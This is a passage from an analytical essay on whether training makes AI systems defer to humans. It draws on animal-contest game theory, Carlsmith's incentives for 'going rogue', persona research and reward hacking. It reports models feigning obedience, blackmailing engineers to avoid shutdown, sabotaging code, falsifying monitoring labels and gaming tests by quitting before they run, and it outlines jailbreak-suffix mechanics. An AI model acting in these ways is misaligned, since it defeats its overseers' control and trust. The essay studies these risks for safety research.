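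Unconditional deference can score higher than calculating when to defer only if the calculation is sometimes wrong or itself lowers the score. Suppose the penalty is 100 and applies every time the learner fights when stronger, but one time in fifty the learner wrongly predicts that fighting is safe. Each mistake loses it 97 points, or almost 2 points per contest on average, so an agent that never fights will do better. Large penalties that are hard to predict therefore favour unconditional deference, but they also favour agents that predict them better, and a more capable agent will make fewer mistakes.

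The order of training could matter for the same reason. An agent that learned to obey before it could work out when obedience benefited it might keep the habit, much as people may have become honest before they were clever enough to lie well. This supports Ngo's plan to begin early, but the habit may not last if later training rewards the agent for calculating whether to obey.

### Deference among animals

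Biologists have studied contests like this one because most fights between animals are unequal. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) looked for evolutionarily stable strategies, meaning that once everyone in a population uses the strategy, no rare mutant with a different one can do better. They insisted that a strategy must specify what an animal will do in every role, such as the larger or the smaller contestant, so observing an animal only as the smaller one doesn't show what it would do as the larger.

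One of their models has the same structure as the contest above. Write V for the value of the prize, D for the cost of losing a fight and x for the stronger animal's chance of winning. "Fight when stronger, retreat when weaker" is stable if

$$\frac{D}{V} > \frac{1-x}{x}$$

With V = 4, D = 6 and x = 0.9, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is about 0.11, so this strategy is easily stable. Always deferring is unstable, because if two animals that always defer share the prize equally on average, each gets 2, while a mutant that fights whenever it is stronger gets the whole 4 when it does. If each individual is sometimes the stronger one and sometimes the weaker, selection between them therefore produces animals that defer only when they are weaker. To produce animals that always defer, someone outside the contest has to punish those who fight, as Belyaev did by not letting aggressive foxes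 breed.

Maynard Smith and Parker also found a less obvious way for the stronger side to give way. Animals can settle a contest by a convention, such as leaving the prize to whoever found it first, even if arriving first makes neither of them stronger. The convention can last because anyone who breaks it ends up in a costly fight. This sounds promising for people, who might hope for a convention that AI systems defer to humans regardless of strength. But a convention under which the stronger side always retreats is stable only if

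$$\frac{D}{V} > \frac{x}{1-x}$$

When the stronger side wins 90 percent of fights, the convention holds only if the harm from losing is more than nine times the value of the prize, and at 99 percent it must be more than 99 times. With the figures in the example, a self-interested AI would keep to the convention only until its chance of winning reached 60 percent. Maynard Smith and Parker call this arrangement "paradoxical" and doubt that it is common in nature.

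Funnel-web spiders show conditional deference. *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (Maynard Smith, 1989) describes how two spiders fighting over a web first shake it, which reveals which of them is heavier, and the lighter one retreats. An experimenter can turn a likely loser into a winner by gluing a small lead weight to its back, which changes which spider retreats without changing what either one wants.

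Maynard Smith recalled that many students of animal behaviour used to explain everything by motives. He once had to point out that an antelope caught by a cheetah had wanted to get away but couldn't. It is easy to make the same mistake about AI by assuming that a system that has never taken control doesn't want to, when it may only be unable to.

An AI that defers conditionally could at least give some warning before it stops deferring. In another of Maynard Smith and Parker's models, two animals, such as rams, fight in rounds, and each lost round harms the loser more than the one before. If the stronger ram wins at least 95 percent of rounds, the loser should retreat after a single round, because it can infer that it would probably lose the next one too. If the rams are evenly matched, 72 percent should continue until they have lost four rounds. An AI that was unsure of its strength would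 have a similar reason to try small challenges first. People would benefit from that only if they noticed the challenges and reacted.

### Which incentive does the training change?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has a more precise way to describe what keeps an agent in line. In a series of essays called *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he compares an AI's best way of going rogue, which means seeking power that its developers did not intend it to have, with its best alternative. The choice depends on four incentives:

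- Satisfaction is how good the AI finds the best option that does not involve going rogue.
- Ambition is how much it wants the power it would gain.
- Inhibition is how much it dislikes the things it would have to do to get that power.
- Failure aversion is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system, with a 50% chance of getting away with it. Her satisfaction is how much she likes her current job and salary, and her ambition is how much she wants a life on the run with $10 million. Her inhibition includes her reluctance to lie and steal. Her failure aversion is mostly her fear of getting caught.

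As a simplification, write S, A, I and F for the four incentives in that order, and p for the chance of success. The AI goes rogue if

$$p(A - I) - (1-p)F > S$$

With A = 4, F = 6 and the other two at zero, the left side is 10p − 6, the same as in the contest. As p approaches 1, the term with F disappears and the condition becomes A − I > S, so an agent that holds back only because it fears failure will stop holding back as it grows stronger. Inhibition still counts when success is certain, so an agent with an inhibition of 5 would not take the prize of 4 even if nobody could stop it.

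A penalty for fighting could change the agent in four ways. The agent might come to fear the penalty, which raises its failure aversion, or to dislike disobeying for its own sake, which raises its inhibition. It might also lose interest in the prize, which is what Ngo wants from a worker with no goals of its own, or come to enjoy following instructions. All four changes produce the same behaviour in training. Only the increase in failure aversion is sure to stop preventing fights when the agent becomes much stronger, but a penalty produces that change most directly.

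The others have limits too. An inhibition of 5 is enough when the prize is worth 4, but not when it is worth 100. A very capable AI may also find a way round its inhibitions. Carlsmith discusses this "nearest unblocked neighbor" problem, in which an AI that will not lie finds a route to power that does not involve lying. Training that penalises fights does not discourage theft, just as executing hot-tempered men may have left planned aggression intact.

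The form of the inhibition also matters. An AI that wanted to follow as many instructions as possible over its lifetime would have a reason to resist shutdown, since it could not follow any afterwards. Carlsmith thinks the AI should instead reject any action that does not follow its instructions, even if obeying now means obeying less later. He compares this to a person who refuses to tell a lie even when refusing will lead her to tell five lies tomorrow. In his posts, Ngo does not say which form his agents would learn, and a reward that adds up over a whole task might well encourage them to maximize total obedience.

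Carlsmith thinks developers can pursue safety by restricting what an AI is able to do as well as by shaping what it wants. Societies prevent crime in a similar way, partly by teaching children that it is wrong and partly by making it hard to get away with. If an AI faces real obstacles to taking over, a moderate inhibition against trying and a moderate fear of failure may together be enough to stop it, even if neither would be alone. They would not be enough to stop an AI that could take over easily and in many ways.

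### A test that cannot be run safely

Developers can't safely use the most direct test of which incentive has changed, which is to give the AI a real chance to take over and see what it does. Carlsmith explains why in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. If the AI takes the chance, the developers may not get to correct their mistake. They have to train and test it in situations where misbehaviour would not be catastrophic, and then hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where it would be. He calls this "generalization without room for mistakes".

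He does not think the problem is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him if given a good opportunity, even though the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon without being able to rehearse the whole landing. The AI also only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it will meet, not in every imaginable one. Developers can study an AI's behaviour far more thoroughly than anyone has studied a human's, by running it through huge numbers of controlled situations at low cost.

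The comparison with a friend helps less than it seems to, because it relies on long experience with human friendship, and there is no similar record of AI systems that became stronger than the people they used to obey.

In Ngo's simulated worlds, developers can make the learner strong enough to take over the simulated humans' whole world without putting anybody at risk. They could do this thousands of times and penalise the learner whenever it seizes power, which would be much better than training it only as the weaker party. But an agent that can tell the simulation from reality may learn only that seizing power is a bad idea in simulations, and penalising it for taking staged opportunities could even teach it to recognise them.

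In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger (2020) assessed a plan based partly on Ngo's, with an added check of the network's internals. Researchers would look for dangerous reasoning before releasing the AI, and start again if they found any. Hubinger thought this could plausibly catch an agent that had learned the wrong goal and was not hiding it. He thought it was unlikely to catch an agent that was trying to fool the researchers, unless the checks were part of training and stopped deception from developing.

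### Obeying in order to survive

In the most direct objection to Ngo's proposal, a commenter on *Multi-agent safety* suggested that training might select for agents that want to live and know they will be killed if they disobey. Once outside the simulation, these agents would have nothing to fear from disobeying. In Carlsmith's terms, training would have given them failure aversion but no inhibition.

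Another reader used Ngo's own argument against him. If a would-be chief executive can learn to feign obedience more easily than it can lose its desire for resources, the same should hold for an agent learning to follow instructions. It could work out that obeying helps it survive and get resources. Hubinger raised the same possibility in his overview.

Ngo agreed that this was a concern but gave two reasons for hope. First, fine-tuning an agent to run a company comes perhaps 99 percent of the way through its training, whereas training it to follow instructions could begin after about 20 percent, when its motives would be less settled. Second, developers can choose instructions that work against whatever the agent wanted at the start, which is much harder to do with the task of running a company.

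The second reason is stronger, but it works better for resources than for survival. An order to give away food puts greedy agents at a disadvantage. But if the punishment for disobedience is death, an agent that wants to live will also obey that order. To reward obedience without also rewarding a desire to survive, developers would have to order agents to do things that destroy them. Natural selection is unlikely to favour such obedience, because a dead animal has no more offspring, but gradient descent could, because developers can reward an agent's last action and then continue to train the same network. A desire to survive would then be a weaker explanation for obedience, though an agent might still obey only because it wanted the reward.

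### Loyal to whom?

Training might also make agents loyal to the wrong beings. Hubinger worried that agents might cooperate with each other but not with humans, just as people might not cooperate with very different aliens. Steven Byrnes, who studies how an AI could have something like the brain's social instincts, suggests how this could happen. He thinks human brains have several crude, partly redundant ways to detect other people, such as reacting to faces and voices. AI systems trained together in a simulation could instead develop ways to detect each other. They might then treat humans as members of the group, as outsiders, or as things to which social feelings do not apply. Byrnes thinks it is impossible to predict which.

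Byrnes points out that humans are no more consistent about animals. Social instincts influence how people treat some animals, but not how factory farmers treat theirs. A critic replied that a simulation could contain realistic humans, and that it would be odd if an AI that grew up among them failed to recognise real ones. After all, people readily see minds in animals and even in lifeless objects. This is fair about recognition, but factory farms suggest that someone can recognise an animal as a living thing and feel no obligation to it. Realistic simulated humans would therefore help an AI to recognise people, but wouldn't guarantee that it would defer to them.

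Ngo, too, feared that agents might learn to obey a broad class of artificial agents but not humans. He suggested involving real people in some of the training, though he expected this to be too expensive for more than a small part of it. He also wanted to test agents in unfamiliar worlds with AI systems they had never met. Such tests could show that obedience extends to unfamiliar AI systems, but they would provide less evidence about obedience to people, who are slower than AI systems, know less than an advanced one, and may eventually be much weaker.

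Developers might instead write human social drives directly into an AI's source code, an approach Byrnes explores in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. They would not have to hope that the right drives emerge from a simulation, but they would need to know how those drives work.

### Rerunning the human past

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the broader idea behind these simulations. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, they write that some people respond to the differences between evolution and AI training by proposing to train AIs in artificial tribes, facing something like the challenges of hunter-gatherer life. They do not expect the result to resemble a human. They argue that even if the environment were exactly right, gradient descent would probably find solutions other than friendship and honesty to the problems our ancestors faced.

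This is a convincing criticism of plans to recreate human values, since nobody knows which features of ancestral life mattered. But Ngo only needs agents to follow instructions, not to develop friendship, humour or a sense of fairness. He can reward obedience directly at every step, which evolution had no way to do.

Carlsmith (2025) replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that any difference between an AI's values and ours could be disastrous if developers wanted it to run the future according to its own values. But an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power can be safe even with quite alien motives, as long as it refuses in the situations it actually meets. Carlsmith accepts that alien motives make it harder to predict how an AI will apply a rule to a new case. He considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than humans,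 and differs from Yudkowsky and Soares only in being more hopeful that it could work.

Yudkowsky and Soares's point about other solutions still applies, though, because training for obedience could produce either an agent that obeys sincerely or one that obeys because it expects to gain by it. Choosing a simpler target than human values does not make these two agents easier to tell apart.

Hubinger raised a more practical obstacle: reinforcement learning in a complex simulated world could be very expensive compared with training a model to predict text, especially if safety required features that are hard to simulate. He added that developers might not need to train an agent from scratch, since a model could learn to act like one by imitating humans. In 2020 Ngo thought that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, came closer than any other existing AI to his picture of long general training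 followed by brief training on real tasks. He was not yet sure whether it was useful to describe GPT-3 as having motives.

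## Language models trained on human text

GPT-3 learned by predicting text, and later chatbots begin their training the same way. Almost everything a language model learns in pretraining comes from something a person wrote, so if any AI has motives that people would recognise, it should be a language model. But a model that sounds human may want what humans want, or it may just be good at imitating them.

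### What predicting text rewards

During pretraining, each prediction has a cost of

$$-\log p(w)$$

where w is the word that actually came next and p(w) is the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a word that the model thought 50 percent likely costs 0.7, and one it thought 1 percent likely costs 4.6. The cost falls when the model learns anything that makes text more predictable. For example, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that a model can't continue the worked solution to 347 × 28 without understanding how to multiply.

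Writing is also predictable because of the people in it. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, quote a story in which Linda asks David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and he gives her a lukewarm one. To predict that, a model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. It also has to guess who is writing, since a novelist and an angry forum user would continue the same sentence differently. An ideal predictor would combine all the possibilities:

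$$P(w \mid c) = \sum_a P(a \mid c)\,P(w \mid a, c)$$

Here c is the text so far, and a stands for each author or character who might be producing it.

The training loss doesn't depend on how the model arrives at its probabilities. A network that shared David's ambition might predict his story as well as one that only understood it. But the next document might be a sermon or a scammer's email, and no single set of motives fits them all. Training therefore favors the ability to represent many motives, without pushing the network to adopt any of them.

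### The alien actress

In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict the drunks in a bar. She learns each of them as an individual rather than learning to play a typical drunk, just as a language model uses everything written so far to predict one particular next word. She could become extremely good at this and stay sober, and a model could likewise write like a kind person without being kind.

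An actress can imitate motives she doesn't share, which is a good reason not to infer a friendly AI from friendly text. But the actress had a life before the performance, and she has her own plans during it. A network starts as random numbers, and pretraining never rewards it for private ambitions. So the comparison doesn't show that a network which imitates people well has other motives of its own.

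Yudkowsky and Soares have a separate reason to expect strange motives. In *If AIs are trained on human data...*, another supplement, they write that a "complex tangle of machinery" seems to drive today's AIs, and that it sometimes seems to put effort into keeping psychotic people psychotic. They accept that human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but don't think this helps much. They compare it to asking monkeys with typewriters for the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, which improves the monkeys' odds astronomically but still leaves them almost no chance of success.

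The monkeys are a poor comparison because they hit the keys at random, whereas a language model trained on *Hamlet* can quote it. Training doesn't pick minds at random, so we can learn little about AI from the size of the space of possible minds. Yudkowsky and Soares are more persuasive when they argue that an AI's drives might be too loosely related to love or kindness to benefit people. How closely those drives must match human ones depends on what the AI uses them for.

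### Selecting a character

In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, a pseudonymous writer called janus described a language model that has only been pretrained as something that can simulate many characters, rather than being any one of them. Marks and colleagues, who claim no originality for this idea, develop it into what they call the persona selection model. A persona is a stable character that a language model has learned from text and can act out.

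After pretraining, developers train the model on conversations between a user and an "Assistant", making the replies they like more likely. Marks and colleagues think this mainly refines the Assistant's character, using what the model learned in pretraining. On this view, the model is like an author and the Assistant is like a character in its story. It can make sense to ask what the Assistant wants even if the model itself wants nothing.

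Marks and colleagues give examples of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, talking as if it were human. Asked why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, in charge of some vending machines, promised to deliver a customer's order in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. It is hard to see why training would have rewarded that, but a human shopkeeper might say it. In another test, the researchers wrote the start of a sentence in Claude's private reasoning about hiding its secret goal, and Claude completed it with "making paperclips". This apparently alien goal came from human writing. It is a cliché of stories about dangerous AI, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that training would have encouraged it.

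Researchers have also compared models' internal numbers before and after the later training. One group found a direction in these numbers that separates Assistant-like characters from others. The pretrained model already had this direction, which represented helpful, professional humans. Another group found that fewer than 1 percent of the features it examined were new. Marks and colleagues warn that inherited features may be easier to interpret than new ones, so studies like these may underestimate how much is new.

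People disagree about how much of a chatbot's behaviour the Assistant character explains. Those who suspect that something alien lies behind the character often draw the model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask that it could take off. People at the other extreme compare the model to an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no aims of its own.

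Marks and colleagues also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism selects which character the model plays. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions those Olympics. In the second case the system deceives its users even though neither character lies, so anyone who predicted its behaviour by studying the characters would miss the deception.

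Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin. Heads meant Claude would solve a problem about dice, and tails meant it would plan how to poison a city's water. The model had to continue the user's message with the result. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, including ones that swapped heads and tails, the model favoured whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its pretrained version typically gave both results about equal chances.

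A pure simulator of coin tosses would not do this. A shoggoth that shared the Assistant's preferences might, but so might a simulator in which the Assistant's traits had spread to the other characters. Outside the format of a conversation, these models show few signs of having goals. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without that format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. This counts against a shoggoth that pursues its goals everywhere, but not against one that doesn't always act on them. Marks and colleagues don't think such observations favour any of these views much.

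If a language model acts by playing characters learned from human text, it matters which character it plays when it defers. Human writing includes loyal servants and resentful ones who hide their feelings, and both obey a stronger master. Training that penalises an AI for objecting could therefore produce either character. Marks and colleagues worry about a similar case, in which developers train an AI to deny that its interests matter morally and the model infers that the Assistant is lying under pressure. The model might then play an Assistant that resents its developers and sabotages their work.

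They also note that some traits developers want, such as being comfortable with being switched off, are uncommon in fiction, and they suggest adding stories about AIs with these traits to the training data. Tice and colleagues (2026), whose work they cite, found that adding descriptions of well-behaved AIs to pretraining made the finished assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of badly behaved ones made it behave worse. Breeders can't shape an animal's temperament this way, because animals can't learn from written descriptions.

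### How alien are their concepts?

Different networks may come to represent the world in similar ways because it is the same world. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that this is happening, and that it happens more as networks become more capable. To compare two networks, they find each item's k nearest neighbours according to each network's internal numbers, and calculate the average overlap:

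$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_1(i) \cap N_2(i)|}{k}$$

Here n is the number of items, and N₁(i) and N₂(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two networks. If each network lists the ten pictures most like a photo of a dog, and seven are on both lists, that photo scores 0.7.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 networks trained on images and found that those that could do more tasks were more similar to each other than the weaker ones were. They then compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image networks' arrangement of the pictures. They suggest this happens because training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them.

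Later work supports a weaker version of the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the original measurements. According to a summary in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent similarity may come from chance correlations, which become more numerous as the space of possible correlations expands. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) corrects for such effects and still finds that networks represent the relationships between items in similar ways, and that the similarity generally increases as networks get larger. The similarity is much weaker when the test requires distances to match precisely. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging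 to.

These results fit with the finding that AlphaZero learned chess concepts without human games. A language model's concept of a dog is probably quite like ours. But captioned pictures are a poor test of concepts such as honesty or consent, which matter more for safety and are much harder to see in a photograph.

Adversarial examples are the usual evidence that AI concepts are alien. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a network gets them wrong. One commenter on *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* concluded that networks process information in a qualitatively different way from human brains. Another cited a study in which people guessed better than chance how a network would classify adversarial images that looked like pure noise. People apparently pick up some of the same patterns as networks, but guessing better than chance doesn't mean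 the images fooled them.

Language models have similar weaknesses. In 2023 Zou and colleagues searched for strings of near-gibberish that make chatbots comply with harmful requests. The search favoured strings that make the reply begin with something like "Sure, here's", after which the most likely continuation is to help. Marks and colleagues compare this to getting an author drunk, so that the author writes the character badly. They likewise explain mistakes that few people would make, such as claiming that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, as failed attempts to play a human-like character.

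That may well be true, but it makes their theory hard to test, because any inhuman act can then count as a failed attempt to be human-like. A chatbot that helps a poisoner also does much the same harm whether the cause is a bad motive or a bug.

### What models seem to prefer

In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues looked for motivations more directly by asking models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They then tried to account for the choices by assigning each outcome a utility, a number for how much the model favours it. This worked better for larger models, whose choices were more consistent. The models had some preferences that few people would defend, such as placing different values on lives in different countries.

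Critics doubted that such answers reveal stable values. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in the same year that models' answers to questions about values changed considerably when researchers presented the questions slightly differently. A model forced to choose between two outcomes also can't reply that it has no preference. The coin test avoids this problem because researchers never ask the model for an opinion, but it covers only ten tasks. Its result was also unsurprising, because developers train chatbots to refuse requests like the one about the water supply.

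The motives behind misbehaviour have mostly been easy to recognise too. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which models from several companies, faced with fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximise a business's profits and colluded with other sellers to fix prices. In July 2026 Anthropic published four case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AI and coached whistleblowers.

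People do all of these things. But people also wrote the scenarios, which tend to include things that would tempt a person. If a model had a goal that no human had thought of, a test built around blackmail would probably not reveal it.

### From insecure code to a villain

The best-known example of surprising behaviour in new situations is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code in which the assistant introduced security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, about 20 percent of the trained model's answers were hostile or harmful, and some said that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

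The context of the examples matters a great deal. As Marks and colleagues recount, when the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the model learns to write the same code but doesn't become broadly misaligned. They explain this by asking what kind of character would give each reply. Suppose the model starts out treating the Assistant as 98 percent likely to be honest and 2 percent likely to be malicious. An honest programmer adds a serious flaw by accident once in a thousand times, and a malicious one does so on purpose half the time. After a single flawed example, the odds become

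$$\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{honest})} = \frac{0.02 \times 0.5}{0.98 \times 0.001} \approx 10$$

so the malicious character is now about 91 percent likely. If the user had asked for the flaw, both characters would have been about equally likely to supply it, and the odds would hardly have changed. (These numbers are invented to show the reasoning.)

Actual training follows this arithmetic only loosely. Thousands of such examples should leave no doubt that the character is malicious, but the model still gave acceptable answers to most of the questions. Perhaps the training also favoured other characters, such as a careless or sarcastic one, or perhaps the malicious character usually behaves well. Marks and colleagues themselves think that the strict version of this idea, in which training only changes the probability the model assigns to each character, goes beyond the evidence.

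Evidence from inside GPT-4o fits their broader account. Wang and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature that becomes more active in models with emergent misalignment. Strengthening this feature increases the bad behaviour, and suppressing it makes the behaviour less common. The feature also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, so the training on code seems to have activated a representation of such characters that the model had already learned. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns of activity that control other character traits.

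This villain is human in its concepts and in its wish to dominate others, which people have written about for thousands of years. The change that produced it was more alien. A programmer whose employer told him to write sloppy code would not normally start to admire tyrants. The model linked the two behaviors because they go together in text, or at least in the kinds of people who appear in it. In another experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century.

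The effect of asking for the insecure code is good evidence that these connections are easier to predict for someone who knows how the model learned. But *A Case for Model Persona Research* allows that some personas may be partly specific to AI, with combinations of traits that no familiar human has, which would make knowledge of people a less reliable guide. Familiarity also does not make a villainous persona any safer.

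### Carlsmith's case for safe but strange motives

In a November 2025 essay written shortly before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith questions whether an AI needs human-like motives at all. He summarises Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives, that the world these AIs would most like is one humans would consider worthless, and that a superintelligent AI could take over and create that world. Carlsmith has some doubts about the strange drives, but he mainly argues that they wouldn't lead to disaster.

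He calls a motive "human-like" if it is built from human concepts. An AI that wanted to make as many paperclips as possible, and meant by "paperclip" what we mean, would have a human-like motive even though no human wants that. His claim that AI motives may be human-like therefore means that developers may be able to aim them at something people understand, not that AIs will want what people want.

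Carlsmith's main reason is the order in which a language model learns. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness while natural selection was shaping their motives, but a language model has to learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" before developers start rewarding it for either. He accepts that an AI can understand honesty without caring about it, but thinks a concept present from the start is more likely to shape the AI's motives. Evidence that later training reuses what the model learned in pretraining supports this view.

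He also argues that the misbehaviour seen so far mostly serves goals that people can recognise. Some models have deceived people or resisted shutdown to be helpful, to be harmless or to finish a task. Others did so after adopting a different persona, or perhaps because they had come to value power or survival for its own sake. He had not seen a model reason that it was an alien, that the world it most wanted would be worthless to humans, and that it should therefore scheme to take over. He thinks the absence of this reasoning is at least worth explaining, since models were starting to have the abilities such a plan would need.

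Carlsmith complains that people worried about AI often count bad incidents as evidence but not the many cases in which models behave well in new situations. One reader replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had not expected bad behaviour so early, so good behaviour now does little to change their minds. That position is consistent, but if their theory predicts that AIs will behave well until they are much more capable, its supporters can't treat today's incidents as strong evidence for it either.

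Carlsmith's central argument depends on what the AI is for. Yudkowsky distinguishes a "sovereign" AI, which people would trust to reshape the whole future without correction, from a "corrigible" one, which has imperfect motives but lets people correct it and doesn't take over. Carlsmith accepts that a sovereign AI with slightly wrong values would be a catastrophe. An agent that searches very hard for the best future by its own standards will probably choose an extreme one, where small differences in values have huge effects. He adds that even a sovereign AI with perfect values would take control from humans to achieve what it values. He therefore doesn't want developers to build one.

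An AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power needs less precision. Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second AI will sometimes be dishonest where the first would not. But two honest people also disagree about odd cases, and we can still trust both in most situations, including some unusual ones. Schmonesty needs to match honesty in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets.

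Carlsmith compares an AI refusing to go rogue to an image classifier labelling photos of cats. The classifier can label new photos reliably even though adversarial examples fool it, but a search for the picture it scores as most cat-like might produce something bizarre. Refusing to go rogue is more like labelling photos because the AI only has to recognise certain actions and reject them. Carlsmith says that Yudkowsky and Soares argue at length that an AI's motives will generalise imperfectly, but not that the imperfections will lead it to seek power in the cases that matter. There are arguments that slightly wrong values lead to a worthless future, but he knows of no comparable argument that a slightly wrong rule against seizing power leads to a takeover.

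He has several reservations. Companies will want AIs that pursue goals over years, such as making money, and rules against seizing power will get in the way. An AI that gives the rules too little weight will break them when enough is at stake, while one that gives them too much may be too cautious to be useful. A rule may also stop applying properly when the AI changes how it understands the world, as if someone had defined lying in terms of Newtonian physics and then learned quantum mechanics. Advanced minds may also tend to resist being servants. His argument does not help with an AI that fakes good behaviour, and he thinks strange motives are one way such an AI could arise.

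Carlsmith finds it quite plausible that current models would turn out to have very alien motives if we understood them properly, which makes new cases a particular worry. Another of his essays, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, treats extending concepts to new cases as a kind of philosophy. He worries more about whether AIs will be disposed to do this in a human-like way than about whether they will be able to. He hopes moderately capable AIs that follow instructions about as well as today's can help researchers find a better way to build more powerful ones.

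Yudkowsky and Soares reply in advance to part of this, arguing that a superintelligent AI would constantly be in situations radically unlike its training because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith answers that these two changes need not happen together. Developers could make an AI more intelligent only while it has no dangerous options, test it thoroughly at that level, and then give it more options without modifying the AI any further. This plan is sensible, but it requires companies that are racing each other to be patient.

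The best objection to Carlsmith comes from a reader of his essay, who thinks it is a mistake to treat safe behaviour as something that simply carries over, well or badly, to new cases. A capable AI that plans to achieve results will treat a rule as another obstacle. Suppose schmonesty wrongly approves one dishonest action in 10,000. An AI that takes ordinary actions will rarely come across it, but one that searches all 10,000 for the most profitable action the rule permits will find it if dishonesty pays well enough. Even a small gap can therefore make the rule fail. Carlsmith recognises this problem, but his comparison with cats leaves it out, because nothing inside an image classifier is trying to get a photo mislabelled.

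The same reader explains that rules work better in humans because people care about being a certain kind of person. Their brains reward them for thoughts that fit that self-image, so the rule is part of what they want. The reader expects developers, by default, to train an AI's planning to achieve results in the world and add the rules as an "outer shell".

This objection applies most strongly to an AI that learned to plan mainly by pursuing results. If Marks and colleagues are right about personas, a language model may have something closer to a self-image, because it plans as a character, and that character may be one who doesn't lie. But they expect that massively scaling up the later stages of training would give models more opportunity to develop goals that don't belong to any character.

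## Language models trained by reward on tasks

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what a person would have written. Reinforcement learning then strengthens whatever behavior scores well, even behavior that a person would be unlikely to show.

Suppose a model attempts the same programming problem eight times. Seven attempts are honest and fail. In the eighth, the program quits before the tests can run, and the scoring software counts that as a pass. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the average for the group. Roughly, it adjusts the parameters by

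$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_i (r_i - \bar r)\,\nabla \log p(a_i)$$

where a_i is what the model did in attempt i, p(a_i) is the probability it gave to doing that, r_i is the reward and r̄ is the average reward. If a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average is 1/8. The update makes the trick more likely, with a weight of 7/8, and each honest attempt less likely, with a weight of 1/8. Once all eight attempts use the trick, every difference is zero and learning stops.

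The trick is an example of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the intended task. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model tries, so its earlier training still matters. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026) gave models a mathematical task that they could solve or appear to solve by tampering with the program that checks the answer. When just 1 percent of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed cheating, the cheating resurfaced during reinforcement learning and spread to other kinds of task.

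Models also differ in how readily they cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes tests in which GPT-OSS, a model from OpenAI, exploited flaws about 25 percent of the time without being asked to look for them. Qwen, another openly available model, did so less than 5 percent of the time, and had also been slow to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning.

### How behaviour selects motives

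*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a theory of how this pressure affects an AI's motives. The theory's basic unit is the cognitive pattern, which is any computation inside the AI that influences its actions. A motive is one kind of cognitive pattern. For example, part of a robot's network might make it reach for rubbish whenever rubbish comes into view. If reaching for rubbish earns reward, training strengthens that part of the network, and the pattern gains influence over what the robot does.

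The theory predicts motives in four steps:

1. Draw a diagram of causes and effects that runs from the agent's actions, through whatever training measures, to the reward, and from there to the pattern's influence on the finished system.
2. Place a possible motive on the diagram and work out how an agent with that motive would act.
3. Follow the arrows to see how much those actions would increase the motive's own influence.
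4. If several motives do equally well, ask which of them the network was more likely to form in the first place.

Whether training strengthens a motive can depend on the agent's abilities. For example, an agent might want a high number in the file where its developers record past rewards. Training will strengthen this motive while the agent can raise the number only by passing tests. Once it learns to edit the file, it will do that instead, and training will no longer tend to strengthen the motive.

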